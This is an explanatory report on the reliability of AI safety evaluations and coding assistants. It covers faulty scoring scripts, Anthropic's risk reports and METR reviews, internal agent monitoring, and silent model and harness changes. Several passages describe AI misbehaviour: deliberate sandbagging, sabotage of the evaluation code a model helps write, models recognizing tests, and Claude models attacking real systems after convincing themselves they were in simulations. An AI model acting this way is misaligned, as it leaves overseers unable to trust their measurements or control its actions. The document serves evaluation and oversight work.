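Code written at this pace is harder to understand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) covers a post by the Claude Code team, which says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product's code. Claude now writes roughly 90% of it, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A product team may manage without fully understanding its code because users complain when something breaks, but nobody complains when a test gives a wrong score.

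### From a faulty line to a wrong conclusion

The script from the first section gives a model a hundred hacking tasks and reports the percentage it solved. Suppose the developer adds safeguards if the score reaches 50%, and the model solves 56 tasks. Fifteen runs have logs that were cut off at a size limit, and 12 of those runs were successes, since the model needed many steps to solve the harder tasks. The script crashes on these logs, so an engineer asks the assistant to fix the script.

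| What the edited script does with an incomplete log | Calculation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the target computer to see whether the attack worked | 56 of 100 | 56% |
| Leaves the run out | 44 of 85 | 52% |
| Counts the run as a failure | 44 of 100 | 44% |

All three edits stop the crash, but the last one lowers the model's score below the threshold. If the previous model scored 40%, a score of 44% looks like ordinary progress and nobody investigates. Testing more versions of the model would not help much. Anthropic tests several snapshots from training and takes the highest scores into account, which protects against one weak snapshot, but a faulty script would lower every snapshot's score.

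A review can also go wrong by leaving out relevant logs. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agent doing the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

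Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The first search had wrongly left out transcripts before the review stage, so reading the selected ones more carefully would not have corrected the count.

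These incidents began with another fault, a misconfiguration that connected Claude to the open internet during tests described to it as simulations without internet access. Anyone who relied on that description would have concluded that the model's attacks could do no harm.

Faults in training code take longer to affect a conclusion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions. If the scoring program has access to that reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making the reasoning less useful as evidence of the model's intentions.

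Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discloses one such error, which gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected the training of Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. Finding nothing alarming in such a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model trained without the error.

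### Mistakes, deliberate underperformance and sabotage

All of these faults can occur without bad intentions. An assistant makes an honest error when it tries to do the task and gets it wrong. It sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe.

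Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from February, counted altered safety research as sabotage whether it happened "inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". The April update on Mythos Preview narrowed the definition by excluding "honest mistakes". That is reasonable for an assessment of misalignment, but it means the April rating of "very low" risk doesn't cover the scoring fault in the example if a model introduced it by mistake.

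Testing for honest errors can't rule out sabotage. Suppose reviewers check 300 of an assistant's changes to evaluation code and find no fault. As with the brake team's record, they can claim a fault rate of at most 1% if the unchecked changes resemble the checked ones. That may hold for honest errors, since an assistant that misunderstands a log format will probably do so whether or not anyone is checking. But sabotage can depend on what the model infers about its situation, such as whether a change will be reviewed, so the unchecked changes may differ from the checked ones.

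According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its August risk report that models may recognize evaluations more often than researchers believe. A model that recognizes an evaluation might underperform because a person told it to, because it tends to avoid behaving dishonestly, or because underperforming could help it get deployed or face less monitoring. A low score could also reflect a lack of ability, and repeating the same test would not reveal the cause.

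Accidental faults should raise some danger scores and lower others, so a series that only lowered them would need an explanation. An honest team can produce this pattern by searching harder for bugs after an alarming score, which delays a release, than after a reassuring one. Suppose a script starts with five faults that raise the score and five that lower it. If the team finds four that raise it but only one that lowers it, four of the remaining five make the model look safer than it is.

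### Anthropic's case and the circularity objection

Anthropic gave two reasons for believing that Opus 4.6's work on its own evaluations posed no significant risk. It considers models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The *Sabotage Risk Report* sets out the reasoning in more detail:

- Opus 4.5 was similar in training and ability, and its wide use had produced no warning signs.
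- The training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. As a check, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for this danger. No rating exceeded 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority.
- Researchers who deliberately trained misaligned models mostly got ones that misbehaved inconsistently or readily admitted to lying.
- Simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internal workings, monitoring of real use and outside testing all failed to reveal dangerous goals.
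- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.

Some of this evidence may have come through the infrastructure that Opus 4.6 helped to debug. If the model did have dangerous goals, it could have influenced the results that Anthropic cites to show it has none. The ratings by Opus 4.5 have a similar but milder problem, because models from the same developer tend to share errors.

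An example with invented numbers shows how much the objection could matter. Suppose that, based only on how a model was trained, we estimate a 1% chance that it has dangerous goals. Suppose also that a sound assessment would expose such goals 90% of the time and would always pass a model without them.

| If the model had dangerous goals, its edits would | Chance that the assessment exposes them | Chance of dangerous goals after a clean result |
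|---|---|---|
| Leave the assessment intact | 90% | 0.1% |
| Disable half of its power to detect them | 45% | 0.55% |
| Disable all of it | 0% | 1% |

For Opus 4.6, the objection weakens Anthropic's case but doesn't overturn it. At worst, it cancels the reassurance that the assessment provided, which leaves the risk no higher than the starting estimate. Some of the evidence also came from outside Anthropic, since the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs each tested the model.

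Letting a model edit the code that tests it is a greater concern with later models, because the developer's starting estimate of the model is less certain. Anthropic gave less weight to the comparison with earlier models for Mythos Preview, whose abilities had grown more than in previous releases. A more capable model may also be given more of the evaluation work.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern goals, so neither reduces the risk of honest mistakes. The January incident shows that an assessment can lack relevant evidence without anyone having tampered with it. The incident took place before the system card for Opus 4.6 came out, and Anthropic found it about seven months later. It isn't proof of dangerous goals, since the test had told the model that it was in a simulation.

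### What METR accepted, and why the rating rose

Anthropic published four ratings of the risk from misaligned models in 2026. The February rating appears in both the *Sabotage Risk Report* and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series that covers all its models. The June rating comes from the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that gave the rating as "low". The last comes from Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

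| Month | Main model assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The reports treat harm to safety research as a separate risk and divide it into diffuse sandbagging, where a model does slightly worse work across many safety projects, and targeted sabotage, where it undermines a particular one. The distinction matters for evaluation code because rerunning an evaluation may expose one altered result, but when the work is generally mediocre, there is no particular result to question.

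METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* and agreed with its overall rating. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the results might be less reliable because models can recognize tests, and it pointed to minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It also considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence in the rating came partly from the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is valuable here because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's evaluation code, although it is weak evidence of what a model does inside the company.

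Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August in response to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the increase reflects a cautious reading of the incidents and doesn't mean Anthropic had discovered a model with dangerous goals.

The incidents raised doubts about both the models and Anthropic's ability to notice their behaviour. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of one incident, in which Mythos 5 correctly recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The office also notes that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI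 disclosed a similar failure, and doubts that Anthropic's own systems would have found the incidents. That doubt is a critic's inference, but the timing supports it.

METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

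The November review had access to far more information, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had admitted that it was less confident in this part of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. The dispute is therefore far more about how much the measurements can still establish than about whether the models were dangerous in July.

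### Monitoring and code review inside Anthropic

Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Business Today, one monitoring system checks every action before it takes effect, and another reviews the agents' activity afterwards. The first blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to at least 21,000. The second flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

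These figures show wide coverage, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed or how well the monitors detect ordinary programming errors. An edit that counts incomplete logs as failures looks like the routine maintenance the engineer asked for.

Code review is the more natural place to catch a scoring fault. The August report lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block a change, alongside restricted environments and automatic classifiers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on its chat service and concluded that automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three. That is a real gain, because the checks of the time had missed all of them. But the other two-thirds would still have reached users, and a scoring fault that causes no outage might never be included in such an analysis.

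A safeguard also has to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another disclosure from August, that filters against biological weapons were off for these chats over eleven months. An evaluation team faces the same kind of risk if it assumes a monitor or test is active because the documentation describes it.

### Freezing the evaluation code

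A developer can prevent a model from editing its own tests by finalizing the evaluation code before the model is available. The developer stores a digital fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes if any character changes, and records it with every score so that anyone can see which version of the code produced which result.

In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic made the small mistake of describing a change to the grading of one benchmark, BenchCAD, that was not yet part of the runs behind the published scores. Comparing fingerprints would have revealed the mismatch before publication.

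Freezing the code preserves any faults already in it, and a new model can break tests that worked for its predecessor. The new model may run for longer and exceed the log limit, as in the scoring example, and the team then has to change something shortly before a release. The team can limit the damage by keeping the raw logs, running the old and new scripts on the same logs, and having a person examine every result that differs. In the example, the results would differ only for the 15 incomplete runs, and an engineer who checked them would find 12 successes that the new script had counted as failures.

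### Giving the work to people or another model

It is better for people to start by writing just the scorer themselves, because it is often short and every result passes through it. Writing all the evaluation code by hand would be slow at a company where Claude writes most of the other code. The assistant can then work on the parts that set up the tasks and collect the logs, though a fault there can still distort the score.

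An older model from the same developer may be easier to trust because people have observed it for longer, but it is more likely to make mistakes in difficult code. A model from another developer should make fewer of the same errors as the model under test, but using it would expose confidential tests to a competitor's system unless the developer doing the testing can run the model on its own servers.

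The team should test the scorer, whoever wrote it, on logs with known outcomes, including a successful run with an incomplete log. People can also judge a random sample of real runs. If the scorer has misjudged 12 of 100 runs, a sample of 30 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misjudged only one, the chance is 30%. A few hours of reading can catch large faults, which are most likely to move a score across a threshold, but a score of 49% or 51% needs closer examination when the threshold is 50%.

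This sampling works against both deliberate manipulation of the scorer and honest mistakes, as long as the logs are genuine and the model plays no part in choosing or judging the sample. It doesn't help if the model underperformed in the test itself, because the people checking the sample would correctly give a poor performance a low mark.

### Replication by outsiders

An outside group that writes its own scorer and runs the model on its own systems avoids any fault in the developer's code. Most of METR's published scrutiny of these reports has not worked this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, drew on evidence that included passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it is much less likely to expose a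 script that miscounts incomplete logs, because the argument is based on the script's result.

Outsiders also make mistakes, and a single outside partner built all the evaluations involved in Anthropic's four incidents. If a developer and its reviewers use the same partner's tests, the same misconfiguration can affect both, so a replication needs its own test environment as well as its own staff.

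Full replication takes a lot of resources, and a developer may not want to hand over an unreleased model or details of dangerous tests. A less demanding option is to give outsiders the raw logs and have them write a scorer without seeing the original. In the example, two scorers that treated incomplete logs differently would disagree on up to 15 runs, and someone would have to find out why. Even preparing material for outsiders can help. Anthropic found the incident that its own search had missed while assembling the transcripts for METR.

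## How an assistant changes without notice

A test of a model, including a replication by outsiders, applies only to the configuration tested. Providers often change that configuration later without renaming the product. Cases from 2025 and 2026 include changes to every layer, from default settings to weights.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and was making more mistakes. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

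| Change | Layer | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | Settings | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | Harness | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | Harness | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after five weeks the company reversed its decision.

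The second change was meant to reduce the processing needed when a user returned after a long break. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a conversation for a while and then delete it, after which they have to process everything again if the user returns. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning along with the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. With the change, Claude Code was supposed to drop old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it dropped the reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

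Suppose the brake engineer asks for a wider limit in bends, and the assistant reasons that the limit on straight roads must not change. The engineer comes back from lunch and asks the assistant to simplify the function. The edit is still in the conversation, but the reasoning behind it is gone, so the assistant is more likely to remove the distinction between bends and straight roads.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

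Some of these changes were more silent than others. Anthropic explained the new effort default in a dialog inside the product, so LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) overstates the case when it describes seven weeks of silent degradation, although the full explanation did come 50 days after the first change. A dialog also does little for a team that runs the assistant automatically on a server, where nobody would see it.

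The three changes did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call its models, so a team that had built its own harness on the API avoided them. But the faults did reach the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building custom agents, so a team that had built its own agent with the SDK could still have been affected. Choosing a fixed model identifier in Claude Code gave no protection, because the model had not changed.

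### What effort and harness do to a score

Figures Anthropic had published two months earlier indicate how much a default can matter. The Opus 4.6 system card reports results at three effort levels on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

| Effort | Tasks solved | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.1% | 40% fewer than at max |
| Medium | 61.1% | 23% fewer than at max |
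| Max | 65.4% | – |

Lowering effort from max to medium reduces the Terminal-Bench score by 4.3 percentage points, or about four of the 89 tasks. The March change was from high to medium, and the card has no Terminal-Bench score for high effort. That score might not fall between those for medium and max, because more effort doesn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at max. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the effort levels gave very similar scores. A team would have to measure the effect of the change on its own tasks.

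The harness can matter more than a model update. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench, and the model solved 57.5% of the tasks in a general-purpose harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. That 7.2-point gap is larger than the 5.6-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. A single harness update will rarely change as much as switching to another company's harness. Still, a team that requalifies its assistant only when the model changes could miss the larger change.

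### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic's evaluations did show that medium effort was slightly worse. The company saw the drop and misjudged how much users would mind.

The caching bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which ordinary tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers didn't see the bug even when they tested the public version, and finding the cause took more than a week.

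The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing because none of the original tests was sensitive to the damage it caused. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

As part of the investigation, Anthropic reran its automatic reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for teams that use a model as a reviewer, since a newer one may catch more, but it is only one bug, and the engineers already knew it was there. Anthropic doesn't say how often Opus 4.7 would find it in repeated runs or how many false alarms it would raise on sound changes.

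The result also means that teams should record which version of a model reviews their code. If a routing change, for example, moved the brake team's reviewer from Opus 4.7 back to Opus 4.6, the review would still run and produce comments, but it might miss a fault of this kind.

Anthropic now promises to run evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality, and to have more employees use the public version. These measures should catch more faults before release. Anthropic has also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but these commitments don't include telling users before a prompt changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one commenter who asked for such notice because Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt.

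Some users had better evidence than an impression. Before Anthropic had explained the change in Claude's behaviour, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, described it using 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. LeadDev reports that she found Claude had shifted from reading files and gathering context first to editing first. That habit is dangerous in code like the plausibility check, where other functions depend on the result. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, though the symptoms fit the three causes.

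### Faults in the inference software

Users had also complained about quality six months earlier, for a different reason. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in August and September 2025 that could each affect a user who had changed nothing. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and has to adapt the inference software to each.

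The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

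Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tend to go to the same server as the first. In the extreme case, if 16% of messages were misrouted, 16% of users would have every message misrouted and the other 84% would have none. If each message were routed independently, almost everyone who sent a hundred messages would get some bad answers. Sticky routing helps explain why some users were sure the model had got worse while others saw no difference.

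The share of misrouted requests also varied by cloud service. For Sonnet 4, it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two teams using the same model through different clouds could have had quite different experiences.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the Google chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. A compiler would reject the syntax error, so this was probably the least dangerous fault for the brake team.

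The third was a compiler bug, the kind of defect that safety engineers guard against in their own tools. To choose the next token, the inference software first picks out the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. The compiler had switched some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers to save time, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

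In late August 2025, they rewrote this code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also masked a second bug in a fast approximate method for finding the top candidates. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching debugging tools on or off could also change whether it failed.

Such a fault could be hard to see in the plausibility check. If the model gives "greater than" a probability of 95% and "greater than or equal to" 5%, and the software loses the first option, the model writes the second. The code is still valid, but its meaning is slightly different. Anthropic confirmed the bug for the small model Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

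Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that scores only the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of Anthropic status notices, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes. Anthropic published the full account on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

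### A dated name that led to three models

Google changed the weights behind a model name by redirecting the name to another model. On 4 April 2025, it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the identifier `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On 6 May, it released a newer preview, dated 05-06, and redirected the old identifier to it. On 26 June, it redirected both identifiers to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that kept using the 03-25 identifier would have received three different models in less than three months.

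Google announced the May redirect only on the day it took effect. Kilpatrick (2025) mentioned it near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post about the new model's coding abilities, and told developers that "no action is required". Willison (2025), who maintains a tool for working with Gemini models, rushed out a version that supported the new identifier before he had read that part of the post.

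After the change, one user reported in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, that requests had begun to fail because they reached the output limit. The new model seemed to spend more tokens on reasoning, and these counted towards the limit. Another developer posted figures that fit this explanation. The request had used exactly 8,192 tokens beyond the prompt, which was the default limit. A third user solved the problem by raising the limit to 32,000.

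In the same developer's data, the program had asked for the March model, but a field in Google's response showed the May one. Anyone who logged that field could have spotted the redirect immediately. Another user wrote in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that they had spent hours looking for a fault in their own code.

Developers disagreed about whether Google had broken a promise. The thread's author accepted that previews can change but argued that a date in a name means a fixed snapshot, as it did at other AI companies. Others replied that a preview carries no such guarantee. Google's documentation supported them, since *Experimental models* warned that the company could swap an experimental model "without prior notice". The author's reading of the date was still reasonable, and many developers seem to have shared it.

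Google has redirected other names since. The release notes from Google (2026) show how much warning they gave.

| Name | Date of change | Warning in the release notes | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 | 6 May 2025 | None | Redirected it to the 05-06 preview |
| 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 | 26 June 2025 | 21 days | Redirected it to 2.5 Pro |
| 3 Pro Preview | 9 March 2026 | 11 days | Redirected it to 3.1 Pro Preview |
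| 2.0 Flash | 1 June 2026 | 103 days | Shut it down |
| 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | None | Redirected it to 3.8 Flash |

The October case is the most serious because Gemini 3.7 Flash was generally available, not a preview. Google had released it for general use only eight weeks earlier, as a model for coding and agents, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On the day of that redirect, Google also redirected 3.5 Flash, another generally available model, to 3.6 Flash. Google may have warned customers by email or on another page, but a team that treated "generally available" as a promise of stability would now have the wrong model in its records. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator, lists one more redirect, on 6 November, from a preview of a text-search model to its finished version.

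Advance warning doesn't reach everyone either. Google announced the June 2025 redirect three weeks ahead, but a paying customer who noticed that the output had changed still had to ask, in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, whether Google had replaced the model.

When a provider shuts a model down without a redirect, requests fail and someone has to choose a replacement. One developer in the thread said they would prefer that to hours of debugging. A redirect may be better for a shop's chatbot, because it keeps the chatbot working. The brake team can wait a day for its assistant, so an error message is better for the team than an answer from an untested model.

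### Requests that go to another model

Redirecting a model name affects everyone who uses it. Providers can also reroute individual requests, so two colleagues may get different models on the same day.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it added classifiers that look for signs of hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that high-risk requests go to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic and acknowledged that it would sometimes catch legitimate work. At first, only the latest test version of its command-line tool told users when a request was rerouted, with other versions due to follow within days. The request logs showed which model had responded.

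OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* had warned that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals. Users could not tell from this warning which of their requests had triggered a safeguard.

Both kinds of safety-relevant code could trigger such a classifier. A brake engineer might ask for a test that sends forged messages to the controller, as an attacker would. Someone at an AI developer might ask for help with a script that scores hacking tasks. OpenAI also said that it was applying many of its checks to whole accounts but planned to check individual requests instead. Under an account-level check, the brake engineer's request could lead to GPT-5.2 handling later ones unrelated to security.

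For some API customers, OpenAI may instead suspend access to the model if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold. Requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which interrupts the work but cannot mislead a team about which model wrote its code.

Some assistants, including Copilot and Cursor, offer an automatic mode that chooses the model, which is convenient for everyday work. A team that uses it has agreed in advance to changes of model, and one user's experience with the assistant is a poor guide to how it will handle the next request.

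Even a team that selects a model may not get it for every step. A coding agent can hand parts of a task to helper agents, which may run on a smaller and cheaper model. InfoQ relays complaints from Reddit users, without figures, that Claude Code passes work to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, more often than they expect, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. The complaints still point to a risk, because the helper's mistakes can affect what the main model does. If Haiku searches the repository for functions that use the plausibility check and misses one, Opus, as the main model, may then write an edit that is otherwise correct but breaks that function.

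To tell which model answered, a team needs to log the model name returned with the answer as well as the name requested, because the two can differ. In July 2025, a user reported on Cursor's forum that they had selected Gemini 2.5 Pro but the request log showed the May preview. Google had been redirecting that preview to Gemini 2.5 Pro since 26 June, so if Cursor sent the old name to Google's standard service, the user probably got the right model.

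### What the promises cover

Providers' promises about versions mostly concern the model, while many of the changes above happened around it.

| Name | What the provider says | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fixed model identifiers | The weights and configuration stay the same | Request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and Claude Code's harness and defaults |
| OpenAI's pinned versions | Developers should use them for more consistent behaviour | Safeguards that reroute or block requests, and the Codex harness |
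| Google's experimental models | Google may swap them without notice | The model itself |
| Google's generally available models | They are stable and ready for production | The model itself, if Google redirects the name |
| Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases | They always lead to the latest stable model | The model itself, by design |

The last row, from Google Cloud's *Model versions*, is at least unambiguous. A team that picks such an alias knows that the model will change, but not when.

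In its 2025 account, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Seven months later, it said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements are compatible with the change of 4 March, because Anthropic changed a default in Claude Code, not the model. Anthropic made this change deliberately, and users who never opened the settings got worse answers. Anthropic's promise covers the secret substitution of a weaker model, but a team that relies on Claude Code also needs to know about its settings.

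A model developer's promises do not bind GitHub or Cursor. When a team selects a model in one of their products, GitHub or Cursor chooses the model identifier, system prompt and tools behind that selection. The brake team would need a separate commitment from whichever of these vendors it uses, and it should cover helper agents and defaults as well as the main model.

Vendors can make promises about the harness. Google sells an agent called Antigravity under dated names. In September 2026, it released a version with different tools, which replaced selected lines in a file instead of rewriting the whole file as the old version had. Google published a table comparing the tools and kept the old version running for another 18 days. That is a short time for a safety team to repeat its tests, but the team could at least see what had changed and choose which day to switch.

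Settings can disappear as well. In July 2026, Google deprecated the three parameters that control how randomly Gemini picks its tokens. A team that had used them to make the output more repeatable would have to plan to work without them.

### Complaints without a change, and repairs that cannot wait

Complaints that an assistant has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison therefore found a fault in August 2025 notable. Anthropic had confirmed that an upgrade to its inference software degraded some answers for 56.5 hours.

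Chance alone produces many complaints. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 80% of tasks and 10,000 people each give it ten tasks a week. In any week, about 330 of them will see at least five failures, even though the assistant hasn't changed. If a few dozen of them post about it, their posts look like a wave of complaints.

Expectations change too. A user may start with small tasks, at which the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, and move on to harder ones as trust grows. If it succeeds at 70% of those, the user sees the failure rate triple, even though the assistant is the same. When a model does change, users may disagree about whether it got better or worse. Most contributors to the Gemini thread disliked the May model, but one user in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* found that it followed instructions properly and wrote better.

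Even so, complaints are a good reason to measure an assistant's performance, which requires repeated tasks and some statistics. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble telling users' reports from the normal variation in feedback, but in both cases the reports turned out to have real causes that its evaluations had missed.

Providers also have good reasons to act without warning. If a server is producing corrupted code, users are better off if the provider fixes it within the hour than if it gives two weeks' notice. Advance details of a new hacking classifier could help the people it is meant to stop. But these reasons don't apply to planned changes such as a new effort default, a shorter writing style or a redirect to a newer model, which providers could announce. Even announcing that Claude Code would drop old reasoning after an idle hour might have helped users work out why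 their sessions were losing context, although nobody knew about the bug yet.

Urgent repairs can also alter behaviour. After the compiler bug, Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It mentioned in a footnote that the new method might slightly change which tokens the model can choose, and suggested that a few users might want to adjust their settings. A dated entry in a public log on the day of the switch would not have delayed the repair, and teams could have used it to decide whether to rerun their tests.

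## How to detect that the model has changed

A team that can't count on the provider to announce a change can test for one itself. It sends prompts to the model's endpoint, the address where the provider makes the model available to other programs, and examines only the responses. Because a model gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability, the team has to decide from samples whether today's probabilities are the same as last month's.

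### Why comparing single answers fails

If a team saves an answer and asks the same question a month later, a different answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed. With code, the two answers will almost always differ, because the software picks tokens at random. Short answers vary too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who also asked the same version the same questions twice. Its answers differed on 2.8% of the questions in one case and 7.0% in another. At those rates, a team with 100 saved answers should expect three to seven differences when nothing has changed.

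Matching answers are weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model always writes either "greater than" or "greater than or equal to" in a plausibility check, and that it chose "greater than" 95% of the time last month but chooses it 80% of the time now. One old answer and one new answer would still match 77% of the time.

The team therefore has to compare samples of many answers. Its test needs to rarely report a change when there is none (a low false-alarm rate) and usually detect a real one (high power). Researchers have developed several such tests, one of which depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

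| Method | What the team needs | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | The text of the answers | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The text, and a copy of the model on its own computers | 100 |
| Log-probability tracking | The probabilities of the first token | 10 to 24 |
| Border inputs | The text, at the lowest temperature | 15 |
| Behavioural fingerprints | The text | 800 |

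### Comparing samples of whole answers

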